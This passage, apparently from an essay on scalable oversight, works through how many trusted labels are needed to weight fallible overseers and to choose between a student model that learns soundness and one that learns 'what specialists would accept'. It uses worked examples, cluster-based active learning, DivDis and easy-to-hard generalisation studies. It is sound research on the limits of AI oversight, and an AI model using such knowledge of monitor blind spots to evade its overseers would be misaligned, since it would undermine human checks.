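Since the properties are independent and average zero, the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in the difference from the truth. In world A, overseer 1 is off by 1.5u + z, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The student is off by 1.5u + z − v, so its error is 3.25 + 1 = 4.25.

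| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Error of overseer 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of a student trained on overseer 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training | −1 | 3 |
| Best weights for overseers 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

For overseer 1, dropping v hurts in world A, where the overseer is right about it, and helps in world B, where the overseer has it backwards. For overseer 2, dropping v helps in world A and hurts in world B.

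A student trained on a mixture of the two, with weight w on overseer 1, learns (4w − 2)u + z. The coefficient of u should be ½ in world A and −½ in world B, which gives the weights in the table. In each world, equal weights give an error 0.25 above the best. Li and Cai prove that no way of choosing weights without trusted labels can guarantee a smaller expected excess, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

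The developer is missing only two numbers. The first is the average of v times the true score, which is 1 in world A and −1 in world B, and it determines whether training helps. The second is the average of u times the true score, which is ½ or −½, and it determines the weights. With m overseers, the best weights depend on at most m − 1 such averages, even if the student's representation has thousands of numbers. The true scores are one point in a high-dimensional space, and the developer needs only that point's projection onto the few directions in which the candidate students differ.

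Trusted labels on random proofs estimate these averages directly. In the example, weights based on n correct scores have an expected excess error of 1/n, so four scores do no better than equal weights, while 100 reduce the excess to 0.01. (Someone who knew that A and B were the only possibilities would need only one correct score, because the true scores in the two worlds always have opposite signs.) In general, the expected excess is at most V(m − 1)/n, where V is an upper bound on the average squared trusted score for any proof. With ten overseers and V = 1, 900 trusted labels keep the expected excess to at most 0.01.

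The same theory gives a rough estimate of when the weak labels are worth keeping. Suppose the truth depends on 100 directions in the student's representation, the noise in the trusted labels has a variance of 1, and the best mixture of five overseers leaves an excess error of 0.1. Training on n trusted labels alone gives an excess error of about 100/n, while using them to weight the overseers gives about 0.1 + 4/n. With 200 trusted labels, the excess error is about 0.5 for the first method and 0.12 for the second. The first method becomes better above about 960 trusted labels.

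Random labels may also miss rare cases. If 1% of proofs are of an unusual kind, 100 random labels include none of them 37% of the time, and adding more unmarked proofs does not fix this. Li and Cai assume squared error and a student that learns linearly, and all their experiments are synthetic, so these counts are only a guide for a fine-tuned language model.

### Labelling the disputed cases

Suppose a student could sort 1,000 proofs by either of two groupings, which give different verdicts on 200 of them. A trusted label on one of the other 800 fits both groupings or neither, so it doesn't help a developer choose between them. Because the groupings disagree on one proof in five, a developer who labels proofs at random needs about 25 labels to get five useful ones.

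Five may be enough. If one grouping is right about every disputed proof, and each trusted label is independently right 90% of the time, a majority of five picks the wrong grouping with probability:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is less than 1%, compared with 10% for a single label and 2.8% for three.

This calculation is optimistic in two ways. First, both groupings may be partly wrong. If the better one is right about only 70% of the disputed proofs, a trusted label favours it 66% of the time. With five labels, we would then choose the worse grouping 22% of the time, and it would take about 50 labels to get that below 1%. The wrong choice also lowers accuracy by less in this case, 8 percentage points instead of 20. Second, the errors in the trusted labels may not be independent. If five specialists are all fooled by the same argument, their labels give no more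 information than one label would.

Suppose the rival grouping is "what this mathematician would accept". Even a mathematician who is right about 99% of proofs can't supply any of the five labels, because the labels are needed for proofs on which the two groupings disagree, and those are the 1% that the mathematician gets wrong.

Real candidates are usually more numerous and closer together. Methods for picking the best of many ready-made classifiers have often needed several hundred to several thousand labels, according to *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025). Its method uses where the classifiers agree and disagree to choose which examples to label, and needs over 70% fewer labels than the previous best method. *All models are wrong, some are useful*, which tested over 1,500 classifiers, reports that labelling only the most informative examples reduced the number of labels needed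 by up to 94%. Both methods start from a finished set of candidates, but the mathematician's developers first have to find the groupings that might be right.

### Labelling cluster by cluster

One source of candidates is the clusters themselves. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, start with a tree of clusters, in which each cluster splits into two smaller ones, down to single cases. Their method then works as follows:

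1. Treat all the cases as one cluster and request labels for a few random ones.
2. If the labels show that the two halves of a cluster are purer than the whole, split it.
3. Request more labels from large clusters that still look mixed, and few from those that look pure.
4. When the budget runs out, give every case the majority label of its cluster.

The labels come from random draws within each cluster. This avoids a problem with the more obvious strategy of always requesting a label for the case nearest the current boundary, which can miss whole groups. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, that strategy never examines a group containing 5% of the cases and gets all of them wrong, however many labels it requests. Another boundary would have had an error of 2.5%. *MaxiMin Active Learning in Overparameterized Model Classes* (2019) reports a similar result with 13 clusters. After 13 labels, a method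 that spread its requests according to the data had one label in every cluster, while one that concentrated on the boundary had none in five of them.

Dasgupta and Hsu's guarantee applies if the tree contains m clusters whose majority labels would be wrong for a share ε of all cases. At their usual setting, the error is at most 3ε + η after a number of labels roughly proportional to m/η, where the developers can choose any η no smaller than ε. If both are 2%, the error is at most 8%. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, 400 labels were enough to find 50 clusters with an error of about 12%. The savings were larger in a search for rare classes among 43,500 examples, where the smallest class had about six members. The cluster method found every class after 880 label requests, while random labelling took over 8,000.

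The method depends heavily on the representation. For newsgroup posts, plain word counts gave poor clusters, and the researchers had to try other ways of representing the text. When no clusters match the labels, the method needs about as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, so a student that groups proofs by subject would save the developers nothing on soundness. (When the clusters do match, the error from voting falls exponentially with the number of correct labels.)

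The labels must also be trusted. Suppose the developers used the mathematician's marks, and one cluster held polished but broken proofs. The mathematician would have marked nearly all of them "sound", so the cluster would look pure and the method would stop checking it, even though the mathematician is least reliable there. In the earlier example of ten clusters, where the vote got half the answers wrong, one correct label per cluster would have fixed all 500 mistakes.

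### Training classifiers to disagree

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) deliberately produce competing classifiers. Their example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier based on the animal and one based on the background both fit the labels perfectly. A single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would be enough to choose between them.

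Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Each head must fit the labelled examples, and a penalty makes the heads' predictions on unlabelled cases close to statistically independent. Rewarding disagreement would work less well, because a head that always gave the opposite answer could rely on the same feature. The developers then label the cases on which the heads differ most and keep the head that gets the most right.

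The researchers tested this on a version of the Waterbirds pictures in which every labelled bird had its typical background. Accuracy on the worst-served group was only 7% with ordinary training, 36% with the better of two ordinary networks, and 82% with DivDis. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128 labels.

Lee and colleagues also prove how many random labels are enough to find the best of N heads:

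labels = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best, and δ is the accepted chance of choosing the wrong head. With Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 219 labels for two heads and about 531 for 1,024 heads. The number of labels therefore grows slowly with the number of heads, much as Burns's argument about bits suggested. The formula is conservative because it doesn't account for the heads agreeing on most cases. If the labels are correct and one of two heads is always right, a single label on a case where they disagree is enough to identify it. With Δ = 0.2, 14 random labels have a 95% chance of including such a case.

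DivDis needs labelled examples that are consistent with the right answer. In the earlier example, the mathematician passed all 250 polished but unsound proofs, so a quarter of the marks were wrong, and training on them would push every head away from judging proofs by soundness. The developers would have to use proofs the mathematician marks reliably, perhaps short ones, as the labelled examples and longer ones as the unlabelled cases.

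DivDis proved fragile in later tests. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with D-BAT, which trains a second classifier to contradict the first wherever it can. DivDis worked best when the spurious feature was unrelated to the true one in the unlabelled data, and D-BAT worked best when the two always conflicted. When these conditions didn't hold, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best choice of network and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. A developer who doesn't know the true labels can't easily tell which condition holds.

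Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone would always pick the best classifier available, so these losses come from training that never produced a good one. More trusted labels can't fix that. Training more than two classifiers didn't help much in their experiments either. Lee and colleagues had some success with four heads on images that combined four competing features, but accuracy on the hardest feature rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, barely better than guessing. This is discouraging for soundness, which is probably harder to compute than most of the features it competes with.

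In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train the classifiers to disagree on only some of the unlabelled cases. Their method matches or outperforms earlier methods when the spurious feature fits every training label.

### When no one can label the disputed cases

Suppose specialists can reliably judge any proof of up to ten pages. The groupings "sound" and "what specialists would accept" then agree on every short proof and differ only on some longer ones. A million trusted labels on short proofs would fit both equally well, though they could still rule out polish, typesetting and any other grouping that gives wrong answers on short proofs. How the student generalizes from short proofs determines which of the remaining groupings it applies to long ones.

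Researchers study this as *easy-to-hard generalization*, by training a model on easy cases with correct labels and testing it on harder ones. In an early study of language models, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy data achieved 70 to 100% of the improvement from training on hard data. Easy data could be the better choice when labels on hard questions were noisier or more expensive. The benefit seemed to shrink when the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions was large enough.

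In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues gave models competition mathematics problems, with solutions for levels 1 to 3 and only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Learning to solve the easy problems did not necessarily make models better at the hard ones, but learning to judge solutions could. The result about judging is relevant here because the mathematician's student is also a judge. Results were less favourable in chess, where Burns and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles with correct answers. Those models did well on easy puzzles but underperformed on hard ones.

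Part of the conflict may come from how researchers define "hard". Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, based difficulty on the answers of thousands of language models instead of on human opinion. They used a standard formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability is 2 above a question's difficulty answers it correctly 88% of the time. The researchers fitted these ability and difficulty scores to six benchmarks, divided each benchmark into ten levels, and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit faded at more distant levels, where the model sometimes did worse than with no training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, training on the easiest level helped at nearby levels, but performance dropped quickly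 in the harder half.

Human measures of difficulty were mostly unrelated to these levels. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on one mathematics benchmark, and most were close to zero. Difficulty for people determines which labels are trustworthy, while difficulty for models seems to determine how far training carries over. If the two are nearly unrelated, the proofs that people can judge include some that are hard for the student, which may help overseers. But people could establish the answer to every question in these benchmarks, and the relationship may be different for proofs that no one can check. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters, and Kordi and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning.

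Results from 2026 are just as mixed. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained student models on a stronger model's feedback about their answers. Students trained on school-level problems and students trained on very hard ones had final scores within two points of each other. In translation, by contrast, *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) reports that models used the required terms correctly 89.9% of the time after training on hard examples and 78.7% after training on the same number of easy ones. When a quarter of the examples were hard, models achieved 71% of this improvement. If the same is true of trusted labels, a developer who can afford only a few labels for hard cases should still buy them.

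A change of format may be a bigger obstacle than added difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on simpler versions of a task. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved performance on harder versions in the same format, but the benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedures appeared in a different format. Short textbook proofs may therefore be poor preparation for judging long machine-written ones, even if the same idea of soundness applies to both.

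Measuring success on hard questions requires correct answers, so all of these studies can test only questions that someone could label, a limitation that Hase, Bansal and colleagues acknowledge. The models may also have memorised some of the answers. Even success on every such test would not show whether a grouping matches "sound" or "what specialists would accept".

The student's confidence does not reliably indicate when a task is unfamiliar to it. In the experiment that mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the spread in the models' truth scores came from the mathematics. A model that was confident about mathematics and neutral about opinions would have a share close to 100%. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that separated correct from incorrect solutions well. Canavan and colleagues warn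 that without trusted labels for the task, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

The alternative is to make hard cases easier to label. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses splitting a task into parts that people can judge, either to train the model or to check whether it has generalised correctly. For example, specialists could check a 200-step proof one step at a time. If a checker is right about each step 99% of the time, the chance of judging all 200 correctly is 13%. Taking the majority verdict of three independent checkers on each step raises that chance to 94%. This requires 600 judgements for one trusted label, which might be practical if five such labels are enough to choose the right grouping. The method works only if the proof divides into steps that someone can check, and according to the paper, it is unclear whether such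 methods work for research questions with no clear standard of correctness.
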